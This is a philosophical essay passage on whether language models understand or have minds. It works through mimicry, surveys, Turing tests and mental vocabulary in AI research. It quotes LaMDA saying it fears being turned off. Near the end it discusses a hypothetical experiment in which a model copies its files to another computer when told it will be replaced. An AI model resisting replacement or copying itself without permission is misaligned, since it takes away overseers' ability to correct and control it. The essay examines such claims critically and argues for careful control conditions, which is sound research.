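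A child who learns to say "Sacramento" also copies other people. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a child normally repeats a new word because she has grasped what it refers to, so her own understanding explains the likeness. Defenders of machine understanding could say the same of a language model. The argument puts the burden of proof on them but doesn't refute them.

Schwitzgebel and Pober also concede that training has become more mixed. After learning to match text, models receive rewards for correct answers and for achieving goals, and some use calculators or maps. To that extent the models are no longer pure mimics, though Schwitzgebel and Pober think imitation still explains most of the likeness. They say the argument would no longer apply if engineers someday trained models mainly through direct dealings with the world.

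Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a related difficulty in 2023. Their example was LaMDA, a Google chatbot whose conversations convinced the engineer Blake Lemoine that it could feel. Andrews reproduces part of the transcript in *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand*. LaMDA said that it had a deep fear of being turned off, and that this "would be exactly like death for me." Andrews and Birch use the term *gaming problem* for cases in which a system that feels nothing draws on human writing to produce behaviour likely to persuade people that it does feel. In the extract published by YFile (2023), York University's news site, they add that this requires no intention to deceive, because the training data already contains discussions of what would convince a person.

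In another extract from the essay (LSE, 2023), Andrews and Birch argue that a system need not have feelings to try to convince users that it does, because persuading them could serve many objectives. A companion app whose makers reward it for long conversations would be an obvious example.

Gentner and Jeziorski's rule about causal links explains part of the problem with this argument. People's sentences caused the chatbot's sentences to resemble them, and a causal link of that kind doesn't strengthen an analogy. Here it weakens the inference, because it explains the likeness without assuming the feature we wanted to infer.

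A mimic may still have the feature it appears to have. The viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch, was long the textbook example of a harmless mimic. In 1991 the biologists David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings from butterflies of both species, because the wings could have misled the birds, and offered the bodies to red-winged blackbirds. The birds found the viceroys about as distasteful as the monarchs. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) mentions a similar possibility for AI, that the mechanisms behind an agent's mimicry might turn out to be functionally equivalent to those in the human brain.

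### The same sentence from two boxes

Suppose a woman has two sealed boxes that answer typed questions. The maker of the first assures her that nobody designed or trained its contents to imitate English speakers. That box might hold a person, or a device that prints letters at random. The maker of the second trained a network on billions of English sentences until its answers sounded like a person's. She types the story of John's dinner into each box and asks why he left a large tip. Both print, "Because the lobster was good and came quickly."

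The figures below are invented. The table gives only a 50% chance of such a good answer if the contents understand English, because a person in the first box might be bored or asleep.

| | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer this good if the contents understand | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of an answer this good if they don't | 0.0001% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 500,000 | 1.06 |
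| Chance that they understand, starting from 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | about 1 in 950 |

The sentence and the starting opinion are the same for both boxes, but the sentence is nearly conclusive for the first and nearly worthless as evidence for the second, because an imitator that understood nothing would probably have said it anyway. Birch makes the same contrast in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*. A mouse is more like the first box because, as he says, a researcher who studies one needn't worry that it knows what people find persuasive.

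Andrews and Birch conclude that gamed behaviour is no longer evidence at all. On these figures that is nearly right, but only because imitators without understanding answer well 90 percent of the time. Suppose the woman found a question that they get right only 10 times in 100. A good answer would then have a ratio of 9.5 and raise the chance to about 1 in 100. So training on human text makes a machine's behaviour worthless as evidence only when imitation makes that behaviour easy. This is why researchers look for tests that a machine couldn't pass by imitation alone.

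She might also ask more questions. If the imitator had an independent 10 percent chance of failing each one, a hundred good answers in a row would have a combined ratio of about 220. But if it fails only on unfamiliar kinds of question, she would learn little more from a hundred questions about restaurants than from one. The Ethics Blog (2025), published at Uppsala University, proposes to meet the gaming problem by combining as many indicators as possible, structural and social as well as functional. The same caution applies here, because ten kinds of behaviour learned from the same text are not ten independent pieces of evidence. An indicator from the machine's internal structure would add more, since the makers didn't train that structure to look human.

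The same calculation applies when sceptics cite a chatbot's denial that it understands. If a company trains its chatbot to say that it understands nothing, the chatbot will say so whether or not it's true, so the denial isn't evidence either way.

### Whether training explains understanding away

Some critics go further and argue that because training explains what a model says, there is no understanding behind it. *Deflating Deflationism*, which Keeling and Street wrote with Alex Grzankowski and Henry Shevlin, replies to them. The paper begins with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you could conclude that they had a mind without meeting them, and it would be arbitrary to deny it just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. The authors therefore ascribe a mind to anything that converses coherently, until someone finds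 a good reason not to.

A model's history is such a reason only if it competes with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* argues that "it was trained to predict the next word" often doesn't compete with the mental explanation. A model could predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by working out the logic. Ordinary text contains many such problems, and a model might have learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict.

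Simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equal. The training explanation assumes less, but *Deflating Deflationism* argues that it is uninformative because it fits anything a model prints. In the Sally-Anne task, a test for children, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can work out what other people believe, it should also pass different tests of that ability. We can't predict whether it will just from knowing that engineers trained it on text.

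Other critics say that a model has the wrong history for understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't be based on any idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* answers that models may learn to represent people's thoughts anyway, especially when training rewards answers that people prefer. The critics would have to show both that models don't do this and that understanding requires it.

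I find this persuasive against the claim that training rules out understanding, but it doesn't make a fluent sentence evidence of understanding. A model that reasons would print "mortal" after the line about Socrates, but so would one that had merely seen the line a thousand times, so the word hardly favours either explanation. The point about prediction is more useful for finding evidence that does, namely how well the model handles new problems.

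*Deflating Deflationism* also concedes that training on people's descriptions of their experiences is plausibly a complete explanation of how a model can describe experiences, and that this explanation does compete with the claim that the model has them. So the paper gives no support to Lemoine's conclusion about LaMDA. It defends ascribing beliefs, desires and knowledge to models, which it says we can understand in less demanding terms. On Jerry Fodor's account, for instance, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causes and effects, and a model could have one without feeling anything.

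The paper then finds a use for everyday ascriptions that Searle didn't consider. It treats people's readiness to ascribe mental states to chatbots as fallible evidence about what words like "belief" mean. Ordinary use of the word "plant" helped biologists decide which natural group it picks out, even though people wrongly called kelp a plant. Similarly, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, theorists of belief should look for a kind of state that both people and chatbots could have.

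This evidence is about the concept, and we would still have to examine any particular chatbot, as biologists had to examine kelp. It is also unclear which ascriptions should count, since people say that doors know things too. *Deflating Deflationism* allows us to discount the ascriptions of someone briefly taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. To decide whether today's users are in the same position, we need to know what leads them to see a mind in a chatbot.

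## Experiments on people who ascribe minds to machines

Psychologists studied what leads people to see minds in things long before chatbots existed. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The experimenters made the film by moving cardboard figures a short distance after each exposure.

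The 34 women in the first group watched the film twice and then wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

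Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the movements as the actions of people, then asked them what kind of person the large triangle was. All but one used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Viewers evidently agree closely about a character when told to look for one, but only the first group's responses show that people see characters unprompted. The last 44 women saw the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One described the large triangle as a man struggling with Fate, and another as a prisoner whose killers had come for him.

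In the first group, 33 of 34 women, or 97 percent, described the cardboard shapes as if they had minds. Cardboard has no wishes, so this figure estimates how often people describe mindless things of this sort that way. Heider and Simmel showed no film of real creatures for comparison, but even if every viewer had seen agency in one, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 divided by 97, or about 1.03. The women's stories are much better evidence of what the film-makers had in mind. Heider and Simmel's outline of the film includes a fight between the triangles, and everyone in the first group reported one except the woman who described the film in geometric terms.

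### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that drew similar reactions with words. It searched the user's text for a keyword, broke the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the words between them and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with a nonsense verb in place of "hate". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, so patients credit him with knowledge he doesn't have to demonstrate.

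Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even brief contact with a fairly simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

The story about the secretary doesn't fully support that conclusion. She may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, just as a woman might lock her diary without supposing that it understands her. Weizenbaum's account shows that a program without understanding can draw such reactions, but he didn't say how many users were deceived or compare them with people who typed to a human therapist.

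Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the *ELIZA effect* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. On this definition the user is always wrong, so calling a ChatGPT user's belief an example of the effect assumes the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever, who think chatbots do understand, argue that the impression of talking to somebody soon fades with ELIZA but survives with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the effect. They're right that a lasting impression doesn't establish understanding, but it does show that today's users are reacting to more than stock replies like ELIZA's.

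### What surveys record

Surveys can at least measure how common such ascriptions are. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and gave a rating from 1 (certain that it had no such experiences) to 100 (certain that it did). Sixty-seven percent attributed some possibility of experience to it, and the rest attributed none.

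The University of Waterloo announced the study under the headline "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes". But the 67 percent includes a good deal of doubt as well as belief. Somebody who gives ChatGPT 10 out of 100 thinks it almost certainly feels nothing, but still counts as allowing some possibility that it does.

The more often people used such tools, the higher the ratings they gave. The researchers had expected the opposite, as Colombatto explained in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*. People who know ChatGPT best may have noticed something that others miss, long exposure to friendly, fluent text may wear down people's doubts, or people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot daily or not at all could test whether use raises the ratings, but not whether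 it makes them more accurate.

Experience is also distinct from understanding. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had participants rate ChatGPT on twenty mental states, which did not include "understanding". Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and relief. The researchers treat the two groups as distinct, and a person can rate ChatGPT high on knowing and low on guilt without contradiction.

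Other researchers have studied which features of a conversation raise the ratings. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which people saw consciousness in a model's dialogue more because of its comments on its own thinking and its emotional language than because it seemed knowledgeable. The same feature raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) lists similar cues, including autobiographical remarks and phrases like "I might be wrong".

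An engineer can add or remove phrases such as "I might be wrong" with a line of instructions. If people's ratings rise when she adds them, her instructions caused the rise, because nothing else about the model has changed. The phrase could still be a useful sign if a model produced it more often in answers that were wrong, but respondents who see one short dialogue cannot check that.

The largest of these surveys, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", about a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers removed answers that a chatbot had probably written and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into twenty groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent. Friends made up 2 percent, gods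 1 percent and thieves half a percent.

To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, they used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace the word "AI":

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it"]

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as *anthropomorphic*, meaning that it ascribes human characteristics to AI. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period.

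This is good evidence that Americans changed how they talk about AI, but weak evidence that more of them believe AI has a mind. A person who calls AI a teacher because it supplies facts gets the same score as one who thinks it cares about her progress. The researchers told participants that the task was "not about accuracy", and some of them said in their answers that they didn't believe AI has a mind. One compared AI to a robot that tries to think but has no feelings, and another wrote that it was a computer predicting the next word, with "no understanding".

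It is even weaker as evidence about the machines. The same metaphors implied 8 percent less competence by the end of the period, even though companies had kept releasing more capable models. Perhaps people had come to expect more of AI, or had seen more of its mistakes. Either way, we couldn't have worked out from the metaphors whether the machines were getting better.

### Whether respondents believe what they say

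Heider and Simmel printed one account that shows how misleading a count of ascriptions can be. Its writer called the small triangle and the disc "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt" and apologised for not having caught their exact conversation. She was obviously enjoying herself and didn't think a triangle was in love, but she is counted among the 33 who described living things.

Researchers who study robots often cite the experiment to show that people can ascribe mental states without believing those states exist. Datteri (2024) thinks this is confused, as he explains in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*. A person can ascribe a belief to a robot without saying anything or ticking a box, so the ascription can't consist in doing either. Datteri argues that it consists in what the person believes about the robot, and that people who seem to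 make the same ascription with different degrees of commitment hold different beliefs.

Suppose four people watch a robot reach for a toy horse and agree that it "wants" the horse. One believes the robot really has a desire. Another believes that something non-mental, such as a goal stored in its program, makes the statement true. A third thinks of the desire as part of a story, like Hamlet's wish for revenge. A fourth has no view on whether robots want things but has decided to talk this way because it helps her predict where the arm will go next. Datteri compares her to someone who accepts a premise for the sake of argument, and doesn't count her decision as a belief about the robot.

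All four would tick the same box on a questionnaire, but only the first literally means that the robot has a mind. Datteri found that few studies of robots ask explicitly whether people believe this, partly because there is no evidence that the belief affects how well they predict what a robot will do. That is a fair reason to ignore the question when designing robots, but without it, researchers can't tell from most surveys how many people believe that machines have minds. It would help to add a follow-up question, such as whether the robot wants the horse in the way a child would.

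In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the robotics researcher Kerstin Fischer offer another account of why people talk to machines they know to be machines. They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as an audience treats an actor as depicting a character. A theatregoer can weep for Juliet while knowing that the actress is unharmed, and a woman can comfort a robot that "feels sad" while knowing that it is a machine. If Clark and Fischer are right, what she says is true of the character, and she is making no claim about the machine.

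It is hard to check whether people do this. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be bad at reporting how they think of a robot, so asking them may not settle the question. Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots *are* mere depictions and sometimes that people *take* them to be. These claims need separate support. For example, an audience may treat an actor's tears as part of the play, but that doesn't show that the actor isn't sad.

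### The Turing test as a controlled ascription

A judge in a Turing test has no reason to pretend that a machine has a mind, because her task is to find out which of her conversation partners is human. Her ascriptions are therefore sincere, and we know whether each one is right.

*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the most thorough version of the Turing test so far, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge spent five minutes typing messages to a person and a program at the same time, knowing that only one was human, and then had to say which. The researchers recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people online, and randomly assigned them to be judges or the people the judges messaged. They gave some models a *persona prompt*, an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet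 slang.

| Program | Instructions | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | its 1960s rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | baseline | 21% |

In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The two newer models again used a persona.

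The controls make these verdicts much more informative than a survey. A judge who doesn't know which partner is the machine can't fall back on her general opinion of machines. Having to choose between two partners also prevents a judge who would call everyone human from raising every program's score. That was possible in an earlier test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), where each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges said yes to GPT-4 54 percent of the time.

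ELIZA serves as a check on whether the judges were guessing. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) criticised a large public test for having no such baseline, since inattentive judges could have given any program a respectable score. If Jones and Bergen's judges had been guessing, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time. They chose it only 23 percent of the time, so something in the conversations was influencing their choices.

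It is less clear what the judges were responding to. In the 2023 test, ELIZA scored 22 percent and the best version of GPT-3.5 only 20, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and ELIZA could only rearrange what people typed. A judge who expects a modern chatbot to be fluent and obliging may well think short, evasive replies come from a bored person. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. They tended to take minor spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a model could be judged a machine because it knew too much. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

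The persona prompt works almost like a controlled experiment on surface cues. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human about twice as often when it had the persona, although it was the same trained network in both conditions. If it understood English in one condition, it presumably did in the other, so the difference in verdicts probably doesn't reflect a difference in understanding.

The human participants' results are an even simpler reason not to read "human" as "understands". When GPT-4.5 had its persona, judges chose the real person only 27 percent of the time, hardly more often than they chose ELIZA, even though the real person understood the conversation.

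A defender of machine understanding could answer that playing an introverted young person for fifteen minutes is difficult, and that a model has to understand the instruction to carry it out. This is a serious argument, but the evidence for it is the model's replies to unpredictable remarks, not the judges' votes.

### Why a poor detector can still be right

These experiments don't show that people who see minds in machines are mistaken. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that people are equally likely to ascribe a mind to a machine whether or not it has one, so their ascriptions aren't evidence either way. We know that Heider and Simmel's triangles had no wishes because we know they were cardboard, and we would know it even if every viewer had described only shapes and movements.

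The habit that leads people to see lovers among triangles also leads them to see lovers among people, where they are often right. Their mistakes about cardboard shapes therefore don't show that everything they conclude this way is false. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that attempts to dismiss machine minds by describing a machine's mechanism are often too hasty. Dismissing them by describing the observer's psychology is even hastier, because it doesn't involve examining the machine.

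Freire and colleagues recount the psychologist Justin Barrett's explanation of why people have such a habit. Mistaking a predator for a windblown bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake wastes only a moment, so people are safer if they are easily alarmed. Suppose a walker is frightened by 95 of every 100 hidden predators and 40 of every 100 bushes. Her fright has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 40, or about 2.4, so it is weak evidence of a predator. Her calm has a ratio of 5 divided by 60, or about 0.08, so it is fairly strong evidence that there isn't one.

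By the same reasoning, if people see minds too readily, their failure to see one should be stronger evidence than their seeing one, but only for the sort of thing this tendency evolved to detect. People might not notice a mind that behaved very differently from ours.

### When a judgement counts as testimony

Some ascriptions do give evidence to the person who hears them, as the vet's did to the owner of the limping dog. Suppose a man who reads no Turkish asks a friend whether a chatbot has understood a Turkish contract. She reads the contract and the chatbot's summary, and says that it has. If she would say this 90 times in 100 when the summary was accurate and 5 times in 100 when it wasn't, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of accuracy. But knowing Turkish doesn't help her judge whether producing an accurate summary requires understanding.

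The survey respondents had checked nothing comparable. Colombatto and Fleming's 67 percent is about 200 of 300 participants, but they read the same short description, and many had probably been impressed by the same fluent replies. Two hundred people reacting to the same cue provide hardly more evidence than one person does.

Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make somebody a better witness. Lemoine was an engineer at Google, but he relied on how well LaMDA talked about emotions and about itself, which would have impressed anyone. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that even the experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious. He notes that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, argued with two collaborators in 2017 that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Most people would find that absurd. Experts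 might be better judges of understanding, which may not require consciousness, but a hearer would need some reason to think so.

We usually trust an expert whose methods we can't follow because of her record. A doctor who can tell at a glance that a patient has pneumonia may be unable to explain how, but X-rays can show how often she is right. Jones and Bergen could grade their judges this way because they knew who was human. The students were slightly more accurate than the people recruited online. Nobody can yet grade judges of machine understanding this way, because there is no agreement on which machines understand.

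## Mental words in AI research reports

Most people hear an AI system described before they form an opinion of it. The researchers who build these systems supply many of the mental words in these descriptions, often before anyone knows how well the systems work. A word that a programmer chose to express a hope can then appear in a report, where readers take it for a finding.

### A procedure named UNDERSTAND

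The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this four years before Searle's article. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he gave the name *wishful mnemonics* to labels like UNDERSTAND and GOAL that AI researchers attach to parts of their programs. A mnemonic is a name that helps a programmer remember what a part is for. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine explains in a short appreciation of the paper that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, when it may do something else. She adds that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself.

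Naming a procedure after its purpose is usually good practice. If a programmer calls a procedure SORT, anyone can check whether the list it produces is in order. But when McDermott was writing, nobody had a finished method for understanding, or an agreed way to check for it. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "until proven innocent" merely begging the question, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott recommended that the researcher call it G0034 instead, and see whether he can still convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

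Suppose a programmer wants a program to understand sentences about restaurants. He writes a procedure named UNDERSTAND, which consults a list named KNOWLEDGE and stores its result in a slot named MEANING. The list contains four pairs of words: waiter and restaurant, lobster and restaurant, lobster and sea, sailor and sea. He types "The waiter brought the lobster", and the program prints "restaurant". He reports that UNDERSTAND used its KNOWLEDGE to find the MEANING of the sentence, although the sentence never mentions a restaurant.

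| His name | New name | What it demonstrably does |
|---|---|---|
| KNOWLEDGE | G0035 | Stores pairs of words |
| UNDERSTAND | G0034 | Picks out the words in a sentence that appear in G0035 and looks for a word paired with all of them |
| MEANING | G0036 | Holds the word that G0034 finds |

With the new names, the report says that G0034 found a word that G0035 pairs with both "waiter" and "lobster". That is still true, and it makes the program's limits easy to guess. G0034 ignores word order and any word not on its list, so it can't identify who brought what, and it also prints "restaurant" for "The lobster brought the waiter" and "The waiter refused to bring the lobster". The programmer could have discovered this with the old names, but they gave him no reason to look.

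The printed word "restaurant" is itself a suggestive label. *Truly Part of You*, from the Sequences, recommends replacing all the English names in such a program with random symbols. If we do that here, the program links G0041 and G0042 to G0043, and only a reader who remembers the old labels will think of tables and menus. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, described the general mistake of projecting an interpretation onto something, such as tea leaves, and, when challenged to justify it, reading off more of the same interpretation. The programmer makes this mistake if he defends the name UNDERSTAND by pointing out that the program printed the right MEANING.

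Names like UNDERSTAND aren't evidence of understanding, because the programmer chose the name on the first day and would have kept it whether or not the program came to understand anything. Renaming a procedure also isn't evidence that it doesn't understand. If a surgeon labelled the parts of a woman's brain G0001, G0002 and so on, the woman would understand English as well as before.

Dull names can also hide good work. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post that applies McDermott's term to language models, cites the former AI researcher Philip Agre on how hard it is to recognise real innovation. Some new methods have technical value but look like nothing new, while others have an attractive story and little else. Renaming exposes the second kind but doesn't help readers notice the first.

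McDermott's best-known example was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his verdict that the name caused "a lot of needless excitement" and that it should have been the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". The wiki mentions the *Sussman anomaly* among the reasons to doubt that the program was general. In this puzzle, block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver that pursues one goal at a time might move C aside and put A on B, but then it has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to take both blocks off A before it can move A. A child can solve the puzzle by thinking about the whole tower, but calling the program "general" would not lead anyone to test it on this puzzle.

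### The form of a process and its function

A program may share the structure of a mental process, as well as its name, and still not understand, because the process may not do the same job in the machine as it does in a person. When a person reads a sentence, she draws inferences, stores some of them, and may change her plans or her mood. In their 1980 commentary, Sloman and Croucher accused both Searle and many AI researchers of confusing form with function. They held that manipulating symbols amounts to understanding only if it can interact with such things as beliefs, motives, perceptions and plans.

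Suppose "waiter" and "lobster" make a reader think of a restaurant through the same kind of link that G0034 follows. She now expects a bill, and would be puzzled to read that the waiter then hauled in his nets. G0034 copies a step that occurs in understanding but none of what the step is for, because it only prints its word and nothing else in the program uses the result.

This criticism does not support Searle, who thought that a program lacks the causal powers of a brain. Sloman and Croucher thought it lacked connections to a larger system, which further programming might supply. Sloman later defended strong AI in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* He wrote that filing cabinets contain information but understand nothing, whereas computers already have a significant subset of the characteristics of human understanding, even without AI programs. He thought the remaining argument over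 whether they *really* understand was about definitions. Someone who disagrees with him about that can still use the distinction when a report applies a mental word to part of a system, by asking what the rest of the system does with that part.

### From the name of a test to a headline

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found wishful mnemonics throughout modern AI. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes her example of a program that extracts information from texts. It is natural to say that the program is "reading" the texts, and then to believe, without looking closely, that this is much like human reading. She did not object to analogies as such, since she thinks they are central to intelligence.

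Some of these descriptions are easier to restate without mental words than others. Mitchell quotes the lead researcher on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as saying that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of one game. AlphaGo estimated its chances of winning as it played, so we can replace "thought" with a statement about when that estimate rose, with little loss of meaning. She also quotes IBM's claim on its website that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages". It is hard to say what number or test result could replace "understands" there.

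Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare systems. One is the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE. After a model scored higher on GLUE than the people hired for comparison, a headline announced that Microsoft's AI had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". The researchers had measured a score, and the word "understanding" came from the title of the test.

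A high score on GLUE could be misleading. Some of its questions test whether a second sentence follows from a first, and a program might answer yes whenever every word of the second occurs in the first. It would correctly answer that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor paid the actor in cash". It would also answer, wrongly, that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The actor thought the doctor paid". If most of the questions resemble the first pair, the program scores well with a rule that has little to do with meaning. Mitchell calls such rules shortcuts.

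She wrote in 2021, and models have improved a great deal since. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how successive models reached the top of GLUE and then the harder tests that replaced it. A model that does well on many difficult tests is much less likely to be relying on one crude rule. But the improvement is evidence about the models only because of what answering the questions requires, and it would be equally good evidence if the test had an arbitrary name like G0034.

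### How to talk about language models

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, applied a similar discipline to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). If a user asks a model which country lies to the south of Rwanda and it replies "Burundi", Shanahan proposed saying that the user has in effect asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of text, and that "Burundi" is a good answer to that question. Knowing that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He also argued that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in response to evidence from the world, which a bare model that only continues text cannot do.

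He wanted researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work, especially when a bare model is part of a larger system that can search the web or operate a robot. He didn't ask people to stop using everyday shorthand.

Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and users may then expect everything else of it that they expect of speakers. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed keeping such verbs by describing a chatbot as playing a character. If it writes that it is sorry, we can say the character is apologising, much as we say that Hamlet hesitates.

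Readers nevertheless took the 2022 paper to mean that language models are nothing more than word predictors. Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he did not hold such reductionist views and that his concern, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, was with the use and misuse of words. So a sceptic can't cite him as having shown that models know nothing. His translation removes "knows" from a description of the Burundi exchange, as McDermott's removes UNDERSTAND from a program, and leaves open what an investigation would find.

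Mitchell returned to the subject in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024). Keller and Eisenmann report her warning that describing language models as minds affects how people use them and how people make and apply laws. In a copyright dispute, for example, a company that trained its model on a novel would rather say that the model *read* the book than that the company *copied* it, because people are free to learn from what they read. A court should decide that dispute based on what the company did with the text.

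In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They thought researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, had weak theories and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects.

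The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. When he and his colleagues studied the videotapes in 1979, they found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made, and that his utterances hardly grew longer as he learned more signs. His longest had sixteen signs and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat".

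Summerfield and colleagues recommended proper control conditions and more care with mental language. Suppose researchers tell a model that they're about to replace it, and in 5 runs out of 100 it copies its files to another computer. They could report that it schemed to survive. But if it also copies its files in 5 runs out of 100 when nobody has mentioned replacing it, the threat made no difference, and the results don't support the words "to survive". If it copied its files in 40 runs with the threat and 5 without, the researchers would have found a difference worth explaining, whether or not they called it scheming.

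The comparison with apes is itself an argument from analogy, so it has limits. It shows that two groups of researchers may have made the same mistakes, which is a good reason to distrust a report that contains them. It can't show that models don't scheme. To find out whether they do, researchers have to study the models themselves, just as Terrace had to watch the tapes to learn what Nim was doing. And a model that copies its files without permission may do harm whether or not it wants anything.

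### The text that developers call thinking

The intermediate text that "thinking" models produce before they answer may contain attempts at different approaches, corrections and fresh starts. Developers also call this text "reasoning". Keller and Eisenmann put that word in quotation marks, though they say that such text improves performance on tasks involving logic. The text has the form of thought, but whether it also has the function of thought depends on whether its content affects the answer.

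Writing text before answering could also help a language model by letting it do more calculation. The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes 1,000 fragments before answering therefore does far more calculation than one that answers at once, and in principle the extra calculation could help even if the fragments made no sense to us.

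A January 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on training a model called R1-Zero, shows how a metaphor can become a finding. The researchers rewarded the model for right answers to mathematical problems, and highlighted an "aha moment" in which it interrupted its working with "Wait, wait" and reconsidered. *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), by Zichen Liu and colleagues, reported similar phrases in several models that had not yet had this kind of training, and found that such self-correction didn't always lead to a right answer. The phrase "Wait, wait" is therefore weak evidence that training had produced a new insight.

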